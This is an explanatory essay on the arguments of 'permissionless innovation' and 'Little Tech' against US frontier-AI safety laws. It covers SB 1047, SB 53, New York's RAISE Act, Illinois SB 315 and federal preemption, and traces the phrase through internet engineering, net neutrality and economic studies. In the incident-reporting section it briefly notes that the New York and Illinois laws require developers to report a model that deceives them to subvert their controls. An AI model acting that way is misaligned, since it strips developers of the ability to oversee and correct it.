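# "Permissionless Innovation" and "Little Tech" as Arguments Against AI Safety Regulation

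## The two phrases and the AI laws they are used against

Permissionless innovation is the policy that governments should allow new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems if they appear. "Little Tech" is a name for technology startups, in contrast to Big Tech incumbents. People who use it usually argue that regulation crushes startups and so protects the large companies that lawmakers wanted to restrain. In the United States, both phrases have become stock objections to laws on the most capable AI systems, from a 2024 California bill to the fight in Congress over whether states may pass such laws.

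The first argument is that nobody knows beforehand what a new technology will be good for. A rule written before people have experience with the technology therefore blocks useful things along with harmful ones, and nobody sees the useful ones that were lost. On this view, it is better to let people experiment and repair the damage afterwards. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, allows an exception if someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm.

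The Little Tech argument is that the same rule burdens a startup more than it burdens Google, because the startup has fewer lawyers and less revenue to pay them. It adds that some incumbents know this and lobby for rules that newcomers cannot meet. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech".

The permissionless innovation argument concerns when the state should act, and the Little Tech argument concerns whom its action hurts. Suppose a legislature orders safety tests before release but exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue. Most startups would have nothing to comply with, so the Little Tech objection would lose much of its force, though perhaps not all, since a startup may depend on a model from a company that the law does cover. The permissionless objection would still apply in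 full, because the tests would still come before any harm. If the legislature instead scrapped every advance duty and let injured people sue, Thierer, who prefers the common law to advance permission, ought to be satisfied, but a ten-person company facing its first big lawsuit might not be.

A person can therefore hold either view without the other. Thierer denies that he wants to protect any particular set of innovators, and his default covers Google as much as a garage startup. Andreessen and Horowitz want a lot from the state, including more high-skilled immigration and a government-wide program to help American technology companies abroad. People use the two arguments together because both so often support the same vote. In one of Thierer's examples, taxi commissions tried to stop Uber and Lyft, which were both the newcomers and the companies that needed permission.

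### Terms

An ex ante rule imposes duties before harm occurs, such as a test, a published safety plan or a licence. An ex post rule responds afterwards, through lawsuits and fines. Statutes mix the two. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began. It would also have let the state attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused death, injury or property damage. The penalty was mostly ex post, although an imminent threat to public safety would also have triggered it.

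The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require the state to restrict an activity before anyone has proven harm. Thierer defines it by its strongest version, which requires developers to prove that an innovation will cause no harm before they proceed. Weaker versions only let a government act on incomplete evidence. A reader who takes Thierer's definition as the general one will see every duty that applies before harm occurs as a demand for proof of harmlessness. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", which is a much lower standard than proof of harmlessness.

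A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The smallest "computing cluster" that SB 1047 would have covered could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and so reach that threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Actual training runs take longer because they don't reach the theoretical speed.

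A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone can run or modify it. Startups often build on such models, which gives them a stake in any rule about publishing weights. But nobody can recall the copies after publication, which makes a policy of fixing problems later harder to apply.

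Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulations that govern them to their own advantage. Andreessen and Horowitz describe incumbents that, having succeeded themselves, use "a wall of laws and regulations" to keep startups from doing the same.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from regulating more strictly than Congress, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. The usual argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different sets of rules. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes", as quoted in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). This complaint resembles the Little Tech argument, but it is about which government should write the rules, and someone who wants a strict national safety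 law could share it.

### The people and companies involved

Adam Thierer wrote his book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and later moved to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups. In 2024 the firm announced that it would back or oppose politicians of either party according to their stance on Little Tech. Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches very young companies, also uses the term "Little Tech". Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, is on the other side of most of these disputes. He wrote both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, as a California state senator.

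The AI laboratories are the companies that train frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are the incumbents in the Little Tech argument, but they don't all oppose regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. This could be a case of regulatory capture, in which big companies welcome a burden that they can carry and others can't. Or the law may require little beyond what these companies already do. The findings in the New York State Senate's text, which closely resembles the Illinois law, describe published safety frameworks as an existing practice among the major developers. The endorsement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it would help to know whether any startup falls under the law.

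### The measures in dispute

- SB 1047, California, 2024. The legislature passed it in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, the date given in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.
- SB 53, California, 2025. Newsom signed it in September, the month given in the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.
- RAISE Act, New York, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
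- SB 315, Illinois, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, which made Illinois the third state with such a law by the count of Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
- EU AI Act, 2024. This is the European Union's general law on AI, and parts of it cover the developers of general-purpose models.
- Federal attempts to override state law, 2025 to 2026. They run from a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, as told in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

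Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals by the end of November 2026. The FRONTIER Act began as a ceiling, which states could not exceed, on rules for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began trying to turn it into a floor, which states could exceed. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

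### What the laws require of developers

SB 1047 had the most demanding testing requirements of the American measures. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The laws that New York and Illinois later enacted contain no equivalent ban. Under both, a large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, largely decides how to test its models, and publishes summaries of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model. In New York, a company that departs from its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

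All of these laws require disclosure. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *What They Are Saying*, issued before the bill was signed, contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans to a government agency in private. Wiener was promoting his own bill, but he conceded that the Californian disclosures are less detailed.

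These measures differ more in what counts as a safety incident than in how quickly developers must report one. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours, as the New York and Illinois laws do, while SB 53 allows 15 days. SB 1047 would have counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. The New York and Illinois laws count a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. They still require a report before any harm occurs in one case, when a model deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On thefts, at least, legislators have moved some way toward Thierer's preference for evidence of actual harm.

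Illinois SB 315 includes an audit requirement, as the vetoed SB 1047 did. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this requirement as what separates Illinois from California, New York and the relevant parts of the EU AI Act, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

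None of the American measures requires a government licence, if a licence means a permission that an official can refuse. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged whether a model was safe enough to release, and could have sent the attorney general its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. Cooley and Wiener don't mention a licence among the European duties on these developers either.

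New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a payment toward the cost of administering the law. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and neither law provides for an official to approve it. An earlier General Assembly version of the Illinois law set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. Critics could fairly reply that the requirement could grow, because both states let the responsible office decide what further information the form must contain.

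Thierer frames his subject as "the permission question", which is whether inventors must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they build and release something. The American measures do not literally require this. But his argument is broader than the slogan, because he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict experiments in advance, and a compulsory safety plan or audit can be such a restriction without being a licence.

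The one actual licence Congress has considered would apply to auditors. A June 2026 House discussion draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would certify those auditors, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains.

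## How the phrase began in internet engineering, and what the internet's record shows

Thierer's "permission question" is about permission from public officials. The internet engineers who used the phrase before him mostly had telephone and cable companies in mind. They called innovation on the internet permissionless because anyone with a new application can put it online without asking the companies that own the wires. This claim about the network's design is compatible with a good deal of regulation. Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's basic protocols with Robert Kahn in the 1970s and later joined Google, used it to ask Congress for more regulation.

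### The end-to-end design

Engineers call the design end-to-end. The network only moves data, and the programs that interpret the data run on the computers at its edges. In *Prepared Statement of Vinton G. Cerf*, Cerf (2006) explained this to a Senate committee using the World Wide Web as his example.

Around 1990 Tim Berners-Lee, who worked at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a server program, which stores pages and sends them on request, and a browser, which requests pages and displays them. To send a page, the server's computer splits it into small packets and labels each with the address of the computer that requested the page. The machines along the route use the address to forward each packet, regardless of whether it holds part of a web page, an email or a kind of file invented after the machine was built. The receiving computer reassembles the packets so that the browser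 can display the page. Berners-Lee therefore had to persuade people to install his programs, but he did not need network operators to change anything.

On the telephone networks of the time, the phone company's exchanges controlled what the network could do, so a new service had to be built in by the company. Cerf similarly contrasts the internet with cable television, where the operator decides what subscribers can see.

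Engineers treated the design as a default rather than an absolute rule. Bennett (2009) calls it a "rebuttable presumption" in *Designed for Change*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. New functions go at the edges of the network unless someone has a compelling reason to put them inside it. Thierer's policy has nearly the same form, with openness as the default and an exception for a compelling case.

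Bennett adds that the early network served a closed community of universities and research sites, overseen by skilled administrators. When the general public arrived, it brought online commerce and video, but also worms, fraud and spam. In eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014), Cerf similarly says that the original design left each computer to defend itself, and that making the network safe would take "legal structures" as well as technical ones. So even by the engineers' own account, the internet's openness left security to its users, many of whom could not provide it.

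### Who coined the phrase

Nobody seems to know who coined "permissionless innovation." Thierer, whose book did a lot to spread the phrase, wrote in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that he had not coined it and could not find out who did. Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and rear admiral in the US Navy. Communications of the ACM's *Remembering Grace Hopper* gives her motto as "It's always easier to ask forgiveness than it is to get permission." Thierer found no sign that she ever used the phrase itself, and he thinks she was talking about bosses and businesses as much as governments. Her motto also fits the internet rather badly, because it assumes there is someone who could have refused permission, and an end-to-end network has no such person.

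The other candidate is Cerf. Komaitis (2014), writing in *Permissionless Innovation: Why It Matters* as a policy official at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, states that Cerf coined the term. Cerf had used the exact words by October 2009, but he does not seem to have invented the older wording. In Senate testimony in February 2006, he spoke of "what some have called 'innovation without permission'" (reprinted at length in context weblog's *protect net neutrality!*, 2006).

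### A slogan for regulation

Cerf used the phrase to argue for net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider must not block or slow some websites and applications to favour others. It is much less clear where he got the phrase.

Until the summer of 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, required local telephone companies to let their customers use any internet provider and to sell those providers access on nondiscriminatory terms. The dispute began when the FCC dropped these safeguards for broadband. That November, Cerf asked Congress for "a lightweight but enforceable neutrality rule" in a letter reproduced in CircleID's *Vint Cerf Speaking Out on Internet Neutrality*.

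Cerf reasoned that the internet's design could not stop access providers from restricting its use. In the dial-up era, a customer whose provider misbehaved could switch to any of scores of others by dialing another number. Most broadband customers lacked that choice. According to FCC figures that Cerf gave the Senate, telephone and cable companies together had 99.5 percent of consumer broadband customers, and only 53 percent of Americans could choose between the two services. A company with so little competition can require permission for new services on a network that engineers had designed to work without it. Madison River, a telephone company, had already blocked its broadband customers from using rival internet calling services.

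In October 2009, Cerf, Crocker, Reed and colleagues told the FCC's chairman in their *FCC Net Neutrality Letter* that they were "advocates for 'permissionless innovation'" and supported his proposed neutrality rules. They rejected the idea that neutrality meant treating every packet identically, and would have let carriers prioritise some traffic as long as the purpose was not to hurt competitors. Free Press, a group that campaigned for the rules, had already warned that carriers would "abolish 'innovation without permission'" if Congress did not act. Cerf kept using the phrase in support of neutrality rules for years. Business Insider's *The Googler known as the 'father of the internet' defends an institution* describes him doing so after Ajit Pai, the Trump administration's FCC chairman, had begun to undo the policy.

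Google had a stake in this because it would have had to pay if carriers had started charging websites for delivery. Anyone who distrusts an AI laboratory that endorses an AI law has the same reason to distrust Google here. A large company was asking the government to restrain the firms it depended on, citing the interests of future startups. This was not regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the rule would have bound the carriers and not Google.

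Bennett objected that a neutrality rule would itself stop people from innovating. Voice calls and live video need packets to arrive quickly and steadily, while email can wait. A network that must treat them all alike favours email, and its operator needs some freedom to experiment to serve calls and video well. He thought campaigners were trying to turn one stage of a changing design into law. The letter to the FCC answers part of this objection, because its signatories accepted prioritisation in principle. But it leaves open who decides which kinds of prioritisation are anticompetitive, and an operator with a new idea might reasonably worry about that.

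### From network operators to governments

Thierer credits Cerf near the start of his book but then changes whose permission is at issue. He writes that the internet lets entrepreneurs offer new services "without seeking the approval of regulators beforehand". He then extends the idea to drones, driverless cars and all other new technology.

He had some basis for the change. In the article he cites, which the *New York Times* published in May 2012, Cerf warned about governments, some of which wanted to give a United Nations agency more power over the internet. The engineers' own definitions often included both governments and companies as gatekeepers. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Arkko (2013), then chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, said that Facebook had needed no permit, no new network and no commercial negotiation to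 start. A permit usually comes from a government, and a commercial negotiation is with a company.

Arkko was writing about how to make standards, though, and his post contains no argument against regulation. He wanted engineers to produce general building blocks that others could use in ways the engineers had not foreseen. This takes a lot of agreement in advance. Berners-Lee could ignore the network operators because thousands of organisations had already adopted the same protocols.

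In April 2014 the ambiguity caused a diplomatic quarrel. Delegates at NETmundial, a conference on internet governance in Brazil, were considering a draft statement that called for "permissionless innovation", and many commenters took this as an attack on the rule of law and on intellectual property. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation — Openness, not Anarchy*, replied on the Internet Society's website that the phrase had never meant that. She contrasted the internet with closed telephone networks, where only the local operator could offer a new service, and only with a regulator's approval. She assumed that a new service would obey local law. Her colleague Komaitis wrote that legal limits exist but that they "kick in after the creator has created". Daigle had not made that claim, which is close to Thierer's preference for ex post rules.

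Two months later Geoffrey Manne, a law and economics scholar, complained that people were misusing the phrase. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, quoted the letter to the FCC as an example. He argued that nobody is outraged when a shop needs its landlord's permission to occupy a building, and that using somebody else's broadband network or copyrighted film is no different. He added that such contracts, unlike government permits, pay people to build things. After learning that Cerf had reportedly coined the phrase and had meant private obstacles all along, Manne published an update. In it he accepted that his own version was the "bastardized" one and said that the original idea had been wrong.

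He may be right about that, but the two versions lead to opposite conclusions on practical questions. If a broadband company wanted to charge websites for faster delivery, Thierer's default would let it try, because this is a new business model. On Cerf's view, the experiment could end permissionless innovation for everyone whose customers use that company's lines.

The same split applies to AI. A startup that reaches a closed model through the developer's servers depends on that developer's continuing consent, whatever the legislature does. A startup with its own copy of an open-weight model is much closer to Berners-Lee's position. A law that made AI laboratories serve every customer on equal terms would promote permissionless innovation in Cerf's sense but restrict it in Thierer's. So anyone who argues that AI laws are a mistake because permissionless innovation built the internet must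 also show that the absence of government rules helped build it.

### The claim that light rules caused the boom

There is such an argument, and it rests mainly on decisions that the US government took in the 1990s.

The earliest step was to let businesses onto the network. Thierer recalls that commercial use of the internet was prohibited until 1989. In 1982, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook warned students that it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's military-funded predecessor, for anything that did not directly support government business. After the government lifted the ban, online shops, search engines and social networks followed. Thierer argues that nobody in 1982 could have listed what the ban was preventing, because those things did not exist yet.

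This is a good example, perhaps his best, but it is a slightly odd case of deregulation because the government was setting conditions for the use of a network it had paid for, much as Manne's landlord might. Cerf describes the same event as the government opening to the public its own backbones, the long-distance lines that joined the smaller networks.

The next decision was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A website generally does not have to pay damages for hosting a libellous comment, although a newspaper may have to for printing a libellous letter. Section 230 does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property. Congress dealt with copyright separately in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a hosting company if it removes infringing material once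 the owner complains.

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. It stated that the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary rules should be predictable, minimal and simple. The Framework was a policy statement without legal force, so if it mattered, it did so by discouraging new laws, which makes its effect hard to test.

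Section 230 is an awkward precedent for Thierer's policy because it removed one of the common-law remedies he prefers to requiring permission in advance. In the late 1990s, American internet companies faced few advance requirements and had reduced liability for what their users posted. If this legal treatment caused the boom, the boom is evidence for that combination. It is much weaker evidence of what happens to an industry with no advance duties and full liability for the damage it does, which is what people propose for AI when they prefer lawsuits to safety plans.

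### Chander's argument

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) makes the fullest legal case for the claim. He argues that so few rivals to Silicon Valley appeared in other countries because American judges and legislators reduced the legal risks of running an internet company in the 1990s, while Europe and Asia kept those risks high. He thinks the usual explanations, which are Stanford, Berkeley and the nearby venture capital firms, may explain why the industry grew in Silicon Valley and not in Boston, but do not explain the difference between countries.

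American startups could get the money to grow because American law removed most of the legal risk of hosting what users post. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in 2005 considering a startup that is less than a year old, has millions of users and is losing money. The users share text, photos and videos, some of which belong to other people. If a court can hold the startup responsible for all of it, the firm might lose its investment to damages and legal fees. An injunction could be just as bad, because it might require the startup to hire more people to check posts than its revenue could ever pay for.

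He also gives examples from abroad. Google and Yahoo worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal and kept their search servers outside the country. A Japanese computer science professor told his students to publish their software elsewhere. David Cameron, then British prime minister, suggested that English copyright law might have prohibited Google's search engine.

These examples show that the legal risks were real to the people who faced them, but they are weaker evidence that those risks decided which companies won. If Google could serve Japan from servers abroad, a Japanese company could have rented servers abroad too, and the professor was recommending something similar. This would have been a nuisance, and it might have been decisive for a small company, but the examples do not establish that it was. The legal contrast was also smaller in some areas. The EU's e-Commerce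 Directive of 2000 protected hosting companies that did not know about illegal material and removed it promptly once they did, which is fairly close to the American rule on copyright.

Chander says that he has not found the "DNA for economic development" and that a law that works in one country may fail in another. He also says that other people bore the burdens of the innovation, for instance through weak privacy protection. He discloses that research awards from Google supported the work.

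He calls American policy "a kind of cobbled industrial policy", in which officials deliberately changed the law to favour one kind of business, so his account has little to do with governments leaving an industry alone. Whether it applies to AI depends on the bill. Because it rests on the fear that one lawsuit will destroy a young company, it counts against a law that exposes small developers to unlimited damages, but has little bearing on one that makes companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a safety framework.

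### Venture capital after the Cablevision ruling

Chander argues from cases and legal comparison. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, tried to measure how one legal change affected investment.

Cablevision, an American cable company, announced in 2006 that its customers would be able to record television programmes on the company's servers instead of a box at home. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement and won in 2007. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision. The ruling was the first of its kind, and it came from a court with a reputation for siding with copyright owners. It suggested that a company could store its customers' films and music remotely without a licence from every studio. This mattered to investors in cloud computing, the business of storing data and running programs on remote machines. Venture capitalists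 had been nervous since record companies sued the investors in Napster, the music-sharing service, and won a settlement that one estimate put in nine figures.

Courts in France and Germany ruled the opposite way at about the same time. In France, rulings between August and November 2008 stopped Wizzgo, an online video recorder, which then shut down.

Lerner and Rafert compared the changes in venture investment with a method called difference-in-differences:

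effect = (US after − US before) − (EU after − EU before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised cloud investment equally in the United States and Europe, such as cheaper computers. They estimate that the rulings led to between $728 million and about $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years, or roughly $73 million to $130 million a quarter. They attribute this to the Cablevision ruling together with the French and German ones, so part of the gap may have opened because the European courts discouraged investors.

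The subtraction cannot remove the effect of another event that affected one side more at the same time, and the financial crisis is an obvious candidate. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a month after the ruling. If American venture capital recovered faster from the crisis, the result would include that difference as an effect of copyright law.

Lerner and Rafert have a partial answer, because they also compared investment within the United States and within Europe. In the United States, they find that investment rose most in the places and sectors that the ruling affected most. In Europe, investment in French and German cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the EU after the rulings there. A financial crisis could produce all of these patterns, but only if its effects happened to match those expected from the copyright rulings. That seems unlikely enough to take at least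 the direction of the result seriously.

The size of the effect is less certain. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* quotes figures from the first version of Lerner's study. Average quarterly investment in European cloud companies rose 27 percent after the ruling, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million, compared with a 41 percent rise in the United States. Europe is the comparison group, and its increase of $1.9 million a quarter is about the size of one modest funding round, so a few deals could change the percentage substantially.

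The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says it commissioned Lerner's original paper, and it helped fund the later one along with Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. The later paper is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but technology companies had an interest in the result.

Lerner and Rafert also say they cannot tell whether society gained. Their figures leave out any investment that established firms cancelled and any films that studios decided not to make.

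This study is also hard to use against regulation because the permission at issue came from film studios and broadcasters. Investors told Lerner and Rafert that negotiating licences with all of them would have been prohibitively expensive, and the ruling made it unnecessary. This is permissionless innovation in Cerf's sense, but not by Manne's definition, under which Cablevision's dispute with the studios was about contracts and property. Manne wrote his complaint the day after the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television, and he criticised its chief executive for describing the result as a step toward a "permission-based system". The best numbers available come from a case in which a court reassigned a property right between private companies. They suggest that legal uncertainty frightens investors, which a badly drafted AI law could also do, but they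 do not measure the effect of a safety rule.

### Rival explanations

The American government paid for the early internet. A contractor built the ARPAnet for the Defense Department in the late 1960s, and the National Science Foundation later funded one of the main backbones. Public money was clearly important, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Europe had both the research and the ideas, yet the largest companies grew in California. Bennett traces the internet's method of sending independent packets to CYCLADES, a network Louis Pouzin created in France in the early 1970s, and Berners-Lee wrote the web's first programs at a government-funded European laboratory.

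Regulation of the telephone companies is a rival explanation for the internet boom, and a harder one for defenders of the light-touch account to answer. Cerf told the Senate that the government had been right to leave the internet itself alone, but that this policy "rested on an existing regulatory framework". He meant the FCC's nondiscrimination safeguards, which were more than a decade older than the commercial internet. He thought the innovation of the 1990s would be hard to imagine without them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was also mixed, since it included Section 230 but required local telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. Anyone who credits the boom to Section 230 needs a reason to ignore that requirement.

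Cerf's account also has a weakness. He warned in 2006 that the loss of the FCC's safeguards had put the internet in "real jeopardy", but American internet companies thrived afterward, both in years with neutrality rules and in years without them. Either the safeguards mattered less by then, or carriers behaved well because they expected to be regulated if they didn't. In both cases, critics of AI regulation can fairly point out that advocates of rules also make predictions that fail.

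Capital is another factor. Lerner and Rafert cite earlier work by Kortum and Lerner on a change in the late 1970s, when the US Labor Department clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital. Kortum and Lerner used that change to separate cause from effect and found that venture funding strongly increased innovation. The change deregulated pension investment, so a country could copy it without changing its technology laws.

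### Bradford and Draghi on Europe

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, discusses several of these causes together in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes the gap between American and European technology companies to Europe's fragmented market, among other causes, rather than to lax American laws and strict European ones. A European startup that wants to expand meets new languages and different national rules. European capital markets are shallower, so growing companies struggle to raise large sums. Bankruptcy law in much of Europe is harsh on founders who fail, which discourages people from trying. The United States has also been much better at attracting talented immigrants, many of whom start companies.

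The order of events gives her some support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that critics mention most often, took effect in 2018, when Google was twenty years old and Facebook fourteen. The GDPR may have affected small firms since then, which economists have studied closely, but it cannot have prevented a European Google in 1998. This does not refute Chander, though, because he blames older laws. The EU adopted its first general data protection directive in 1995.

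Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reads the record differently. In *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the European Commission, he counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He complains that many of these laws are precautionary and dictate business practices in advance. One of his examples is the AI Act, which places additional requirements on general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power. Because the Commission requested the report, his criticism is hard to dismiss as American lobbying.

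Draghi and Bradford blame many of the same causes, including the fragmented market and the shortage of capital. They disagree about how much digital regulation adds to these, and neither has an experiment that could settle it. Counting laws does not measure the harm they do, since one bad law could do more damage than ninety mild ones. Bradford can show that other causes were at work, but that does not show that regulation had no effect.

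Some of the disagreement is also about labels. When national regulators interpret the same European law differently, Bradford can call it fragmentation and Draghi can call it a regulatory burden. The remedy for that problem is a single rule for the whole market, which might be strict. Americans who want federal preemption of state AI laws start from the same complaint.

Draghi reports that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (startups that reached a value of a billion dollars) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. These moves fit the other explanations at least as well as they fit flight from regulation. The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever its head office is, and the AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell there. A firm that moves to California and keeps its European customers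 is still subject to both laws, but it is closer to American investors and a much larger home market.

The best reply is that startups usually sell at home first. A European startup therefore has to follow European rules when it has five employees, whereas an American one can grow large before it has to deal with them. A law that applies equally to all firms can still hold back local ones. This argument is plausible, and it is closer to the Little Tech argument than to Thierer's.

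### What a US–Europe comparison can identify

Europe's record shows that good research and public money are not enough to produce large internet companies. China has very large ones even though its government controls the internet tightly, but the government also kept out much of the American competition.

The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because it covers only two cases, and they have differed for decades in law, language, finance, immigration and much else. Causation may also run backwards. Large technology companies form a powerful lobby against regulation, and countries without them have less to lose from strict rules. Europe might therefore regulate more partly because it has fewer technology giants, and the correlation would appear even if its laws had done no harm.

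Narrower comparisons give better evidence. Lerner and Rafert compare France and Germany with the rest of the EU. All of these countries had roughly similar capital markets and access to the same single market, so most of the differences in Bradford's list matter much less. But the finding is also narrower, covering venture investment in one industry, over a few years, after court rulings on one area of copyright. Nobody can use it to explain why Google is American, or to predict what an audit requirement would do to a company that trains frontier models.

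## Permitted by default: the burden of proof and the exception for irreversible harm

History can't settle what a safety rule would do to an AI company, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Thierer puts it on the people who want the rule, who have to make the "compelling case" for departing from his default.

In the second edition of his book, published in 2016, Thierer adds that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". In his view, a government may sometimes restrict a technology in advance, but only if a rigorous benefit-cost analysis first justifies it. He objects much less to precautions that families or companies choose for themselves than to those that governments impose on everyone. An AI laboratory that voluntarily holds back a model therefore does not contradict his doctrine.

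In 2017 he reduced the doctrine to five assertions:

- Technological innovation is the single most important determinant of long-term human well-being.
- People learn valuable things from continued trial and error, and from adapting to change.
- Constraints on innovation should be the last resort.
- Policy should rest on evidence of concrete potential harm, and not on fear of hypothetical worst cases.
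- Where governments do need to intervene, flexible responses after the fact are almost always better than rigid controls in advance.

Someone could accept that innovation matters more than anything else and still want advance rules for a technology that might cause a disaster large enough to end innovation. The assertion about evidence matters most for AI laws, and it is hard to apply because neither a "concrete potential harm" nor a "hypothetical worst case" has happened yet. If a model helps a tester plan a biological attack in a laboratory exercise, people will disagree about whether the result is evidence or a hypothetical. Thierer conceded in the same essay that neither his side nor the other had a widely shared definition of technological harm.

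### The cost of inventions that never happen

Thierer's first reason for the default is opportunity cost, the benefits people give up when they choose one course over another. He takes the point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted a policy's visible effects with its unseen ones. When a regulator approves a dangerous product, the victims can be identified and can hire lawyers, but people who would have benefited from a useful product that the regulator blocked never find out. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to block too much.

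Nuclear power is the usual example. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock reject Thierer's conclusion about AI but accept this part of his argument. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they write that regulation arguably kept nuclear energy from becoming cheap, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

That estimate depends on how many coal plants cheap reactors would have replaced, which nobody could observe. Opportunity costs in general have this problem. They are real, and regulators probably neglect them, but an opponent of any rule can estimate them to be as large as he likes. Thierer's answer is to require benefit-cost analysis, which at least forces both sides to write down their guesses.

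### Learning from error

His other main reason comes from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who published *Searching for Safety* in 1988. Wildavsky criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know how it will turn out. He argued, in a passage Thierer quotes in both editions, that a person who follows this rule "cannot do anything at all".

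Wildavsky also argues that preventing change can itself be dangerous. The world is already full of hazards, and people reduce them by trying new things. If regulators forbid carmakers to sell an automatic braking system until they prove that it never fails, some drivers will die in crashes that the system would have prevented, even though no one will blame the regulators for those deaths.

Thierer applies this to software in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft essay. Programmers constantly revise algorithms, so most failures are mundane and hard to foresee, and people discover them through use. Rules written in advance can therefore restrict things that would have turned out harmless and miss harms that nobody had thought of.

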